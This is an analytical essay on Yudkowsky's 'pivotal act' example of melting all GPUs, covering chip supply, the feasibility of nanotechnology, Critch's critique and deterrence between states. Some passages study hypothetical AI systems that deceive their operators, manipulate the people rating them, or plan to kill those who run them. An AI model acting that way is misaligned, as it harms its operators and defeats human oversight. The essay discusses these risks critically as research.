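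That would help with the design, but a test chamber can't contain everything the machines would come across outside. It's also unclear whether anyone could keep the designer so ignorant. Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed whether an AI could be good at designing nanomachines without also being superhuman at manipulating people. Yudkowsky's answer was roughly "Perhaps, but not by default". He compared it to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Whatever the system learns about driving red cars will work for blue ones too. He knew of tactics that would reduce the danger, such as limiting how much the system can attend to at once and raising the limit only as far as the job requires, but he didn't think all of them together would make it safe.

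Another reader asked how the machines would recognize a computer. They might destroy everything that performs more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, but some estimates put the human brain at about that level, so the rule would need an exception for humans. The reader couldn't see why this would be dramatically easier than solving alignment in general. This is a good objection to melting all the GPUs, and Yudkowsky was largely making the same point himself.

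### The "mild overestimate" and the act he did not name

Yudkowsky explained why he had to call the example an overestimate. If burning all GPUs were the least powerful act that would work, it would be the right thing to do, and he could no longer say he didn't advocate it.

Yudkowsky describes burning all the GPUs as a "mild overestimate" of the power an AI would need for the easiest act that would save the world. He can disown the example because an easier act would be enough, and still use it as a standard because that act would take only a little less power. If it took far less, an AI much too weak to burn the GPUs might still be able to save the world, and people would learn very little from the example about the AI they need to align.

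The word "mild" applied to the power of the act and the level of machine thinking behind it, not to the extra alignment work. In 2021 Yudkowsky had said that melting the GPUs would take "tons and tons" of that work, and that it posed a larger alignment problem than the easiest act he could see. The easier act might therefore need an AI that is nearly as powerful but has far fewer details to get right. Arbital's example of uploading fifty researchers is roughly like this, because the AI builds a device for its operators and doesn't have to release anything into the atmosphere. But Yudkowsky didn't say in the conversation, the comment or point 6 that this was the act he had in mind.

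He didn't name any other act either, which weakens the argument. A single example can only set an upper bound on *M*, because if melting the GPUs would be enough, the easiest sufficient act takes no more power than that. Yudkowsky also needed a lower bound, since he was arguing that nothing much less powerful would work. Naming the easier act wouldn't have proved that there is a lower bound, but it would have reduced the upper bound and shown readers how large a gap he was calling mild. They could also have looked for something easier still. Instead, they have to take his word for the size of the gap, and the lower bound depends on his separate claim that no weak pivotal act exists.

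He chose a stand-in because of the Overton window. MIRI had similarly declined in 2017 to name its risk-mitigating technologies because some of them were sensitive. Under the published conversation, a reader asked whether he planned to tell the people who would benefit from knowing about the easier act, perhaps deniably or in private, and how anyone was supposed to make intellectual progress on the subject. The question was fair, because researchers who want to build an AI just capable enough for a job need to know what the job is.

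In his later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky described a related problem with publishing his ideas about how AGI will work. He said that if such an idea is true, sharing it does the world a disservice, and if it's false, any argument that depends on it is unsound. He was worried there about helping people build AGI, whereas with pivotal acts he was worried about politics. In both cases, readers get a conclusion without the detail they need to check it.

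Ngo suggested other pivotal acts. Besides alignment research, he mentioned monitoring every potential AGI project, and producing arguments or demonstrations of the danger that would scare the world's main decision-makers into holding back progress. Yudkowsky thought that the monitoring would be either politically impossible or too weak, and that the arguments would require superhuman manipulation. Ngo didn't press the point. He had said that his intuitions about pivotal acts weren't very specific, and at the end of the first session he said he should think about which ones he would be willing to defend. They spent most of their time discussing how intelligence works. Soares later listed the difficulty of ending the acute risk period as one of the two big points on which they still disagreed.

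### A test for alignment proposals

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky suggested asking how a proposal could align a system that people could use to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thought many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because either the system can't do anything so powerful, or it can but is no longer easy to align.

When developers train an AI assistant on human ratings, people score its answers and the training makes it give more answers like those that scored well. Ngo expected developers to do something similar by producing large amounts of data that reward AIs for following instructions. He thought this might make obedience about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in humans, which he considered a pretty good starting point. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, which humans don't have.

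Suppose first that the assistant can only answer emails and explain homework. The raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and a bad one does little harm, so the method may work well. But the assistant can't design nanomachines, so it can't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI.

Now suppose the developers make the system capable enough, and it produces a design for a machine that copies itself. The raters have to score the design, but they can't easily tell whether the machines will affect only GPUs. Checking a design is often easier than inventing it, so their scores are somewhat informative, but they will partly reflect how safe the design looks. Ngo anticipated the objection that scoring plans may teach a system to produce plans that people approve of, whether or not the plans are good.

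The developers can't get around this by trying each design and rating the results. As Yudkowsky put it, "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs", because people would notice the failures even if they survived them. All the ratings therefore have to come from tasks that are safe to get wrong, and the developers have to hope that what the system learned from those tasks still holds on a much harder and more dangerous one.

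Ngo wondered whether training could at least produce a system that spends 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finishes the thought.

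Ngo also suggested training the system to give only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky said he could write a perfectly safe program that does this by printing "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but people could have thought of that without an AI. To produce a plan they couldn't have thought of, the system would need to understand a great deal about the world and how to steer it. He thought the danger came from this understanding, however briefly the system described the plan.

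The point about failed tries is the strongest part of this case because it doesn't depend on any theory of how AI systems think. Whether good behaviour on safe tasks carries over to dangerous ones is harder to settle by argument. If "mild" is wrong, the test is too strict, because it would reject methods that can't handle a GPU-melting AI but could handle the weaker one that people need.

Ngo objected more broadly that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". A proposal can fail the test just because its author never meant one AI to save the world in one go. Yudkowsky replied that many people are optimistic because they think less dangerous uses of an AGI would be enough, and that this was a major point on which he disagreed with them.

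## Would destroying the chips stop AGI?

Yudkowsky said that melting the GPUs and banning new clusters would work, though he never recommended it. This is a claim about hardware and engineering, and people can test it without first working out how to align the AI that controls the machines.

### Chips that are not GPUs

Running a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. A GPU does this work faster and more cheaply because it performs a great many of them at the same time, but any computer can do them.

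Google and Amazon already design AI chips that aren't GPUs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, measures all such chips in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit as a chip's peak speed divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia GPU. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and almost 4 million of those were its own chips, called TPUs. So machines that melted only GPUs would leave about a fifth of the world's AI computing power running at Google alone.

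The operators could solve that by ordering the machines to melt AI chips of every kind. Ordinary processors (CPUs) are a harder problem, because almost every computer has one. A reader of the published conversation recalled a paper from about five years earlier in which a cluster of CPUs had kept up with the GPUs of the time, but warned that its authors probably all worked for Intel, which sells CPUs. The result is also old, and AI chips have improved quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, or roughly a hundredfold in ten years. CPUs would probably be a slow and expensive substitute today, but they might still be good enough for a government that badly wants an AGI and has no rival with better chips.

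The same reader expected chip designers to learn how the nanomachines identify forbidden chips and design an AI chip that passes as permitted. A ban that could withstand this might have to cover many more kinds of chip. Another reader asked about computing spread over many separate machines, as in SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search for radio signals from other civilisations. Training one large AI this way is slow because the machines have to keep exchanging results, but there is no GPU farm to find. To prevent it, the nanomachines would have to detect what computers are doing as well as what they contain.

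One participant replied that the operators might need to make more moves, but that anyone with such an AI could make them. Yudkowsky likewise thought that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things without much more difficulty. That seems right, because an AI that can pick out GPUs all over the planet without harming anyone could very likely learn to recognise a disguised one.

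But this reply means the operators can no longer give one order, wait for the chips to melt and switch everything off. They have to police the world's computing for as long as the ban lasts, while engineers keep adapting, and repeatedly decide which computers people may keep. The job would be open-ended, even though MIRI preferred a task AGI partly because its tasks come to an end.

Melting the chips only once would gain the operators little time at the current rate of production growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power that chip companies add to the world doubles about every nine months. With steady exponential growth, the amount added in the next doubling period equals everything added before it. If a fraction *s* of the stock disappeared today and the factories kept to the trend, the stock would return to its old level after 9 × log₂(1 + *s*) months. That is about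 five weeks if a tenth of the chips disappear, six and a half months for two thirds, and nine months for all of them.

The real delay would probably be longer, since companies that had just lost their chips might hesitate to buy more, and chip factories also need working computers. Still, the calculation supports Yudkowsky's view that destroying the chips without a lasting ban would bring only a "brief spasmodic costly delay".

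### How complete the destruction must be

In a comment on Critch's post criticising pivotal acts, an engineer argued that sabotage would fail because it has to reach every competitor, and competitors use different systems, keep copies of their data off the network, and have unplugged spare hardware in storage. The engineer compared this to Stuxnet, the malicious program widely believed to have damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its makers, perhaps two governments working together, targeted one type of machine whose details they knew, but by the engineer's account they destroyed maybe only 10 percent of the centrifuges.

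That figure is about right. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international nuclear inspectors' reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* and found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The number installed had by then peaked at 8,692, so Iran replaced about 11.5 percent of them. In a later analysis, covered by the newspaper Dawn, they estimated about 1,000 out of 9,000.

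It is less certain that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack. Ordinary breakage of this type of centrifuge can also reach 10 percent a year, although losing 1,000 in a few months was more than expected. Production of enriched uranium rose over the same period.

Even if Stuxnet did all the damage, the 10 percent figure is poor evidence of how much an attacker could destroy when trying to destroy everything, especially with the help of a superhuman AI. Albright and colleagues pointed out that the attackers failed if they wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded if they wanted to break a limited number without being noticed. An attacker trying to stay hidden will leave most of the machines alone. Iran's recovery is more relevant, because its engineers replaced the broken centrifuges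 and kept enriching uranium, much as AI companies would replace their chips.

The engineer's standard of 100 percent is too strict if it means destroying every chip, since nobody can train a large AI on a handful of them. But a small share of the world's chips could be enough. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so a tenth of it would be 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre had about 690,000 in March 2026. A government that gathered the surviving tenth into one programme would therefore have nearly three times as much. Nobody knows whether that is enough computing power for an AGI.

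### Whether anyone could build the machines in time

Yudkowsky's self-copying nanomachines would avoid this problem of reach, but they don't exist. The argument that they could exist starts with living cells, which are molecular machines that copy themselves. Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, which Yudkowsky recommended to Ngo, describes machines built from materials much stiffer than protein. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky treats analyses of this kind as a lower limit on what a superintelligence could make.

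The more careful critics question how soon an AI could build nanomachines, and leave open whether physics allows them. One of them compared nanomachines with circuit boards. An experienced engineer can design a complicated board that works the first time because people already know exactly how every part behaves. Nanomachines have no such well-studied parts, so someone would have to build prototypes in a good laboratory and report in detail how they failed before the AI could improve the design. Starting from living cells would avoid some of this work, but getting the cells to communicate and act together would be a large research project of its own.

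The engineer who brought up Stuxnet made a similar argument from experience. In the systems the engineer had worked on, thinking of a solution had usually taken less than 1 percent of the effort, and building, testing and fixing had taken the rest. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would therefore save very little time. Standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive even before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and new chips took 14 to 24 weeks to make in a factory that already had the right machinery. No existing factory runs without people, so an AI couldn't just take one over and have it make something new.

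Yudkowsky answered the first critic with the example of protein folding. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence would be unable to predict how proteins fold. He considered this the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for proteins chosen to be predictable. AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near a superintelligence, later did it for natural proteins in general. He thought that anyone reasoning like the critic in 2008 would have called AlphaFold 2 impossible.

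AlphaFold's success is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't work out. It is a weaker reason to expect the AI to manage without experiments, because AlphaFold learned from the structures of well over a hundred thousand proteins, which laboratories had measured over several decades and put in a public database.

The most specific assessment of this question comes from someone who runs a molecular nanotechnology company, who made the same point in another discussion. There is no comparable database for the diamond-like parts Drexler had in mind or the chemical reactions that would assemble them. Simulations can't easily fill the gap. The computation required by the more accurate methods grows roughly as *n*⁷, where *n* is the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the system multiplies the computation by 128. With faster methods it grows as *n*³, so doubling the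 size multiplies it by 8, but these methods can get the important forces wrong. Reactions that they predicted didn't work as expected when researchers tried them.

The company head overstated one detail by saying that the most common low-compute method ignores the weak attractions between molecules. Chemists routinely add corrections for them, but they have to check the corrections against cases where they know the answer, and data on such cases is scarce.

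Other participants thought a superintelligence could get around the shortage. It might find a restricted class of designs for which methods that need little computation are accurate enough, as Yudkowsky had proposed for proteins. It might also need heavy computation only for a few basic parts, just as chip engineers simulate a transistor in great detail, then treat it as a simple component when they design a circuit with millions of them.

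One participant imagined 10,000 of the best engineers and scientists with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with limited computing power and no useful experiments. This participant guessed that they had a 40 percent chance of designing the machines. The company head said they absolutely could not, and compared it to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, which no amount of thinking helps with.

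The finger comparison isn't quite fair. No one could calculate from physics how many fingers a stranger will hold up, whereas the known laws of physics do determine how a molecular machine behaves, though calculating it takes a lot of computing power. The dispute is therefore about whether there are useful designs for which a less demanding calculation is good enough, and neither side had an example. On how long the work would take, the view of the person who does it for a living deserves more weight. That person runs a nanotechnology company, and so also has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate how hard nanotechnology is.

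The company head expected "years of hard-won lab work", whether a person or an AI was in charge. If that was right, and Yudkowsky was right that somebody else would destroy the world with an AGI within about two years of the first one, the first group would still be testing prototypes when that happened.

The delay would also hold back a hostile AI that wanted nanomachines, as the engineer noted. The first critic saw this as an opportunity to keep studying and correcting a very capable AI while it still depended on people for anything physical. A group that had decided to melt the GPUs would give up this protection, because its plan would require giving the AI the laboratories and equipment it lacked before anyone had much experience with AIs of that kind.

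But an AI could kill people or take power without nanomachines, as the critic said. The participant with the billion-year thought experiment considered the dispute mostly unimportant, because they expected weaker AIs to make humans obsolete before anyone built a superintelligence. So the doubts about nanotechnology undermine this pivotal act much more than they reduce the danger it was supposed to end.

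### Are GPUs everywhere?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave "GPUs are everywhere" as one reason people can't simply decide not to build AGI. That is true if he meant the chips in gaming computers, but companies train the most capable AIs on tens or hundreds of thousands of dedicated chips, each of which costs about as much as a new car. By Epoch AI's count, which excludes gaming chips, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million dedicated chips by late 2025.

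A few companies own most of these chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. All but Meta rent some of theirs to other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so the chips have many more users than owners. Most of the chips are also in the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10 percent in China.

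The computing power is also in fewer buildings than one might expect. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the 86 sites in its database held an estimated 44 percent of the total computing power. These numbers are rough: a later Epoch AI estimate was 46 percent, with a range from 30 to 79 percent. Some of the remaining computing power may be in large sites that the database doesn't cover yet, rather than scattered across small ones.

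Manufacturing is even more concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the special memory these chips use, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most complex machines that TSMC needs. The main exception is Huawei, which accounted for about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. It had to find other manufacturers after American export controls cut it off from TSMC.

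On these figures, "GPUs are everywhere" is a poor description of the chips that matter most for building frontier AI in 2026. It may become more accurate if better algorithms let people build an AGI with far fewer chips. Even now, the 29 percent that the five companies don't own comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, more than eight times what the largest data centre had in March 2026. Nobody knows exactly where all of them are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

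A handful of companies control most of the world's AI computing power, which weakens the example in a way Yudkowsky didn't discuss in 2021. These companies could switch it off themselves, or the governments they answer to could order them to, without any nanomachines. Finding every remaining cluster, including hidden ones, might well take the superhuman AI he had in mind, and so might dealing with owners and governments that refuse.

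### What else depends on the chips

Destroying the chips would also take computers away from people who don't develop AI. According to the title of You's article, the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI computing power. Weather services, drug companies and film studios run programs on clusters of GPUs, and Yudkowsky's full version would forbid all of these clusters.

Replacing 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $680 billion at the H100's release price of about $34,000. This estimate is crude, since newer chips do more computing for the money, which would lower the cost, while replacing the damaged servers around the chips would raise it. A permanent ban would also end much of the investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks, which has become a leading source of growth in private investment. According to Epoch AI, this investment made up 1.4 percent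 of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, though that figure measures what companies spend rather than what the country would lose.

Destroying the chips would also affect other industries through their suppliers. The companies that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones, cars and games consoles, and demand from AI drove up memory prices for all of them in 2025. If people were free to replace the melted chips, the rush to rebuild would probably raise prices again. Under a permanent ban, the memory makers would lose some of their best customers, and phones might get cheaper.

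The damage would probably rise faster than the share of chips destroyed. A company that lost 5 percent of its chips could drop its least valuable work and move the rest to the surviving chips. A company that lost 90 percent would have to give up work its customers rely on, and many companies would be looking for replacement chips at the same time.

The reader who raised the problem of CPUs described the choice as a curve. Destroying no computers does nothing to slow AGI, while destroying all of them stops it indefinitely but also removes the computers people use to run supply chains and organise the economy. Between these extremes, each extra computer destroyed adds some delay and some harm. Melting only the AI chips would let most homes, shops and hospitals keep their computers, but each way around the ban pushes the operators further along the curve. If people turn to CPUs, the operators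 have to start destroying large groups of those too, including ones that banks, hospitals and power companies depend on.

Arbital's "nice case" allows a pivotal act to cause acceptable collateral damage, and how much damage is acceptable depends on the size of the risk. Someone who agrees with MIRI that the risk of extinction is above 90 percent could reasonably accept a worldwide depression to avoid it. If the risk is 5 percent, the expected loss is 400 million lives. Losing the computers behind payments, medicine and food deliveries might kill a similar number of people, even if it removed all risk from AI.

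## Who would carry out the act, and what would follow

A team that melted the world's AI chips would be destroying property in almost every rich country, including its own. In November 2021, a reader of the published conversation asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government or coalition of governments to back the team. The reader thought that without that backing, the nearest authority would arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate the AGI and force the team to use it for something else.

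### Seizure and the Singapore remark

Yudkowsky began his answer by saying that machines able to melt every GPU could also melt other things, or credibly threaten to. These would presumably include the weapons of any government that tried to seize the AI.

He then conceded most of the reader's point. Even if someone had already solved alignment, he saw no realistic way for a team to get into this position in anything like the current world. He didn't think any of the big laboratories' owners, or the governments they answer to, would knowingly go along with a pivotal act. But he expected them to happily keep making an AI more powerful until it destroyed the world, "so long as it looks like it's not being done on purpose".

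The only exceptions Yudkowsky could picture involved Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. Hassabis might form a team whose work is kept secret from the rest of the company, or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. Yudkowsky mentioned these because he found them much easier to imagine than a way of aligning the AI, not because he recommended them. The political problem looked "a lot less impossible" to him than the technical one, but he didn't know how to solve it, because he thought nobody in charge of a government would understand why the act was necessary. He counted the political problem as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act, along with whatever the team must do afterwards to keep the situation stable.

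The reader doubted that a small state's protection would be enough, because several major governments would be very tempted to seize the AGI and the team. Singapore would also be under enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for having helped destroy a great deal of other people's valuable property without their consent. The reader thought an only partly aligned AGI would be in a precarious position in the hands of a small, geopolitically weak government. Someone replied that Singapore would be much less attractive to threaten if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects, but wasn't sure how true this was.

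It is probably true once the machines exist. Before that, the team has premises, suppliers and staff who might talk, and no way to threaten anyone. If the head of the nanotechnology company was right that the machines would take years of laboratory work, a large state would have years to discover the project and take it over, perhaps with only a court order. A siloed team would leak less, but the company's owners could still shut it down.

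Relying on the threat also changes the AI's job. MIRI wanted an AGI with a limited task that ends, but a team holding off several armies needs to keep ready a weapon it can use against any target. Arbital warns that the people giving the orders will be continually tempted to misuse their power, and this applies much more strongly to such a team.

The reader also complained that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act turned out to have a large political component that the Arbital entry didn't make clear. The reader worried that a miracle might solve alignment and the world might end anyway, because nobody had worked on the easier political problem. This criticism seems fair. The conditions MIRI set in 2017 for a successful project, such as secrecy and a trustworthy chain of command, covered the project itself, not the state it would have to operate in.

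### Critch's case against planning the act

A team's plan to carry out a pivotal act can do damage long before the team has an AGI. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Critch asked his readers to imagine an institution that intends to use AGI, or to help an ally use it, to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counted a method as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. His examples were hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to find and wreck their hardware, and generating mass media campaigns to get the competitors shut down by legal means. A team could also demonstrate one of these powers and then tell its competitors to shut down "or else".

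Critch had heard the argument for doing this from dozens of people, and at least a dozen of them meant it. When he pressed them, they said that of course AGI laboratories should forcibly shut each other down, because otherwise it wouldn't happen. Others said things like "they should just melt all the chip fabs", then told him they didn't really want anyone to do it. He hoped to reduce such joking too, because it could badly frighten people who don't realise the speaker is exaggerating.

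He expected the trouble to start with hiring. The institution would need people willing to adopt, or at least tolerate, a very hostile attitude to the rest of the world. They would distrust the organisations around them, which would notice and stop cooperating. As the institution grew, its members would know each other less well, and people would move between it and other organisations. A new employee with doubts about the plan might then seem likely to betray it, so the staff would start to distrust each other as well.

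If the team eventually got a powerful technology, members who had waited years to make a difference would feel pressure to use it fast, before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves. Critch thought this pressure would make it hard to stop the team from doing something rash that increased the risk of extinction.

The plan would also affect competitors, who could learn of it from employees who change jobs. Those companies would see that whoever got AGI first might take control of the future, including the choice of whose ideas about alignment to try. They might also fear for their physical safety, because an attack on a building full of computers could accidentally injure the people inside. Critch expected frightened companies to become more desperate and take more risks, which would make the first AGI less likely to be safe.

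These are all predictions. Critch reported that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold the "pivotal act" philosophy, so he could not cite a laboratory where the plan had gone wrong in these ways. His prediction about staff turnover is the most convincing, because people in this industry do move between competitors. Turnover would also be a problem for Yudkowsky's siloed team, which would have to keep its purpose secret from colleagues until the work was done.

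Planning a pivotal act could lower the chance that the first AGI is aligned (*a*) but raise the chance that humanity then survives all the later ones (*s*). The chance of both is *a* × *s*. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals' fear of the plan reduces *a* from 30 to 20 percent. The plan then has to raise *s* by half, for instance from 40 to 60 percent, to keep the overall chance the same.

Someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky did, that *s* is close to zero without a pivotal act will readily accept the damage that planning does, because even a modest chance of success is many times better than almost none. Critch started from a higher *s* because he expected outsiders to help regulate AI once they had seen evidence of what it could do. So two people who agree on how much damage planning does could still disagree about whether to plan.

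If a pivotal act turned out to be necessary, a laboratory that had followed Critch's advice not to plan one would have to improvise with an AI it had only just built. Critch proposed that someone else prepare for this possibility.

### Who should be able to shut AI down

Critch agreed that humanity should develop ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is developing one unsafely. His example was a non-nuclear device that people could deploy quickly over a wide area to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He thought this much nicer than explosives or brainwashing campaigns, and guessed that well-intentioned people arrive at the idea of a pivotal act for the same reason.

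He objected to AGI developers planning to build these weapons themselves. Besides the effects on staff and competitors, he thought it risky and frightening to have an AGI invade other people's property, or even recommend doing so, because the AGI might be deceiving its operators in ways they don't understand.

A pulse device doesn't require an AGI, so a government could build it years in advance, practise using it and pass laws about when its use is allowed. That removes much of the danger, but a government that used the device on another country's data centres would be attacking that country and could start a war. Critch didn't explain who would decide that a nation was being irresponsible.

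Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't realistic to expect governments to do this. But he thought it would be incredible if they did, and said he would change how he talked about pivotal acts if the idea worked.

A commenter under *Pivotal act intentions* expressed the same doubt more bluntly, writing that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter argued that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, where they worry about extinction and most organisations don't. Telling them that shutdowns are a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to care. Those who think it can be persuaded mostly don't favour unilateral acts anyway, for the reasons Critch gives. The commenter therefore thought that supporters of pivotal acts were pessimistic about institutions, not making an error in logic as Critch had claimed.

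The same commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action does harm. The commenter thought that urging it on laboratories one has little influence over might be particularly bad, because even the talk does harm and is unlikely to lead to anything useful.

Others defended the act against the complaint that nobody would have consented to it. In a discussion later in 2022, one of them compared it to the work of a fire department, which isn't a government but should put out a burning building first and ask for everybody's input afterwards. The defender granted that it may be a little odd for a few people to make a decision that affects everyone, but thought this mattered very little compared with the death of every human. They applied the comparison only to preventing extinction in the near future, not to other urgent problems such as cancer and hunger.

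The comparison works if everyone can see the fire and the fire engine is safe, but many people don't believe there is an emergency, and the act might kill many of them. Soares wrote in October 2022 that he followed Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if deploying it carried at most a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. At that limit, the expected number of deaths could be 500 million or more. He added that a team able to get the risk down to 50 percent, with an AGI powerful enough to end the acute risk period, should find it easy to reduce the risk much further. Even so, people who put the risk of extinction at 5 percent would be right to refuse those odds.

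Another commenter objected that the word "legitimate", which Critch had originally used to describe global regulation, blurred several claims together. One was the important prediction that if a private laboratory tries to stop everyone else from building AI, they will notice and get angry. That prediction may be correct whether or not anyone has a right to be angry. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback so far and changed the text to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

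Another reply described the dispute as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build an aligned AI the size of a planet in their basement would need no political ability, while a ruler who had cured ageing and taken over the world would need no technical ability. Neither is plausible, so any realistic strategy needs some of both, and having less of one means needing more of the other. The pact with Singapore would have very little political support, and the AI would have to make up for the lack of it, including by protecting its owners. The commenter also thought an AI should be as weak as possible while still doing its job. Political support would let the AI be weaker, and therefore safer, as well as making seizure less likely.

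### Sabotage as deterrence between states

Rival states might also stop each other, an option between a company's plan and an agreed global system. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in Superintelligence Strategy with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this idea, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to make the bid.

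The methods overlap with those on Critch's list, but here states would use them without an AGI, and the threat works best if nobody has to carry it out. The threat is also meant to achieve much less than a pivotal act. States would keep developing AI below the level that alarms their rivals, and a successful attack would probably delay a project without ending it, as at Natanz.

A serious weakness of the proposal is that states would have to strike at the right moment. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack that has already happened. Under this proposal, a state has to act first, using its own estimate of how close a rival is to superintelligence, and no agreed test exists for that. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't detect improvements in the software running inside it. A state that strikes too early may start a war over a project that would have failed,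 and one that waits too long will be unable to stop the project. Supporters can answer that states are good at spying on each other, and that a mistaken covert attack on one training run would do fairly little harm. This answer is much stronger if progress takes years than if it takes weeks.

If states did adopt a policy of mutual sabotage, a pivotal act would be even harder to carry out. Besides the nearest government's police, the team would face rival powers, all with a policy of attacking it, because a group about to save the world with an AGI looks the same from outside as a group about to rule it.

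A commenter on Critch's post suggested that the owner of a safe AGI could also practise deterrence. The owner would leave other projects alone and shut down an AI only if it actively tried to harm many people, while using the safe AGI to develop defences such as vaccines. This breaks fewer norms than shutting down every other project in advance, but it depends on people being able to survive the first attack. The commenter later pointed out that a careful project might also grow more slowly than careless ones and lose the lead that deterrence relies on.

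### Leaving the future to others

A team that carried out the act and kept its AI would have more power than any government in history. Soares wrote about what it should do next in an October 2022 essay, "Don't leave your fingerprints on the future." He said it would be great if a competent worldwide collaboration were managing the arrival of AGI, but since there wasn't one, preventing a catastrophe would fall to whoever was in a position to do it. He considered it morally imperative that this small group not then decide how the future goes.

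His reason was that moral progress is real and nobody's current values are good enough to make permanent. He asked readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, and argued that a company, government or nation that did this today would be making the same mistake. He thought the team should prevent anyone from destroying the world with AGI, then hand the larger questions to a healthy process that lets people's values keep developing. This is the stable period in MIRI's 2017 chain, except that the people who bring it about also have a duty to hand over those questions.

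Soares was fairly optimistic that the people who carried out the act would do their duty. He thought that once the immediate danger was over, humanity could take as long as it needed to study its options. He also thought that a team able to align an AGI would have shown unusual competence and sanity, and that people like that would tend to see why they shouldn't impose their own values. As far as he knew, all the serious alignment researchers were already trying not to.

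The last part of this is hard to rely on. Being good at engineering doesn't make people willing to give up power, and researchers' intentions before they have great power are weak evidence of what they will do once they have it. A state might also have taken over the project by then.

Soares's two instructions are also in tension. Somebody has to keep preventing dangerous AGI for as long as the danger lasts, and as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, this may eventually require monitoring ordinary personal computers. Whoever does this is still in charge of something very important. If the team hands the job to an international body, the team has to choose the body and write its rules, and both choices will affect the future for a long time. The duty is easier to fulfil with an act like uploading fifty researchers, because the uploads don't have to police anyone, although somebody still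 has to choose the fifty.

### How the time could run out

Soares assumed that people would have plenty of time once other AGI projects were no longer a threat. A LessWrong writer disputed this in a post renamed *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* in October 2024. The writer chose very optimistic assumptions to isolate one problem that remains despite them.

A group of people keep improving a method for making themselves more intelligent. As a precaution against side effects, they use each new version on only a quarter of the group. Eventually they build a limited AI that uploads them and gives them unlimited time to think, with no danger from any other AI project. It keeps them calm and rational, and it ensures that the next AI they build will have exactly the goal they choose for it. That AI will be a Sovereign, so the outcome depends on choosing the right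 goal. The limited AI will let them launch the Sovereign if a majority votes in favour. A majority can also take away the votes of members whom the method has harmed.

The group already has a popular proposal for the goal, and nobody has found a serious flaw in it. They plan to keep improving their minds and to study the proposal for a very long time before deciding.

Then the quarter who received the newest version of the method realise that it has changed their values. In the writer's example, they now see a certain type of technical plan, perhaps a fragile one, as bad in itself. They want nobody ever to carry one out, even where failure would be harmless or fun, though nobody else cares about this. If they wait, the others may discover the change at any moment and take away their votes. Even if the others don't notice, the next version will probably produce another generation whose values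 have drifted in a new direction.

If the Sovereign is launched soon, however, the newest generation can still influence details such as how the Sovereign will resolve disagreements between people and who can switch it off. They know the proposal might have a flaw nobody has noticed, but they may decide that this is a smaller risk than losing control to people with different values.

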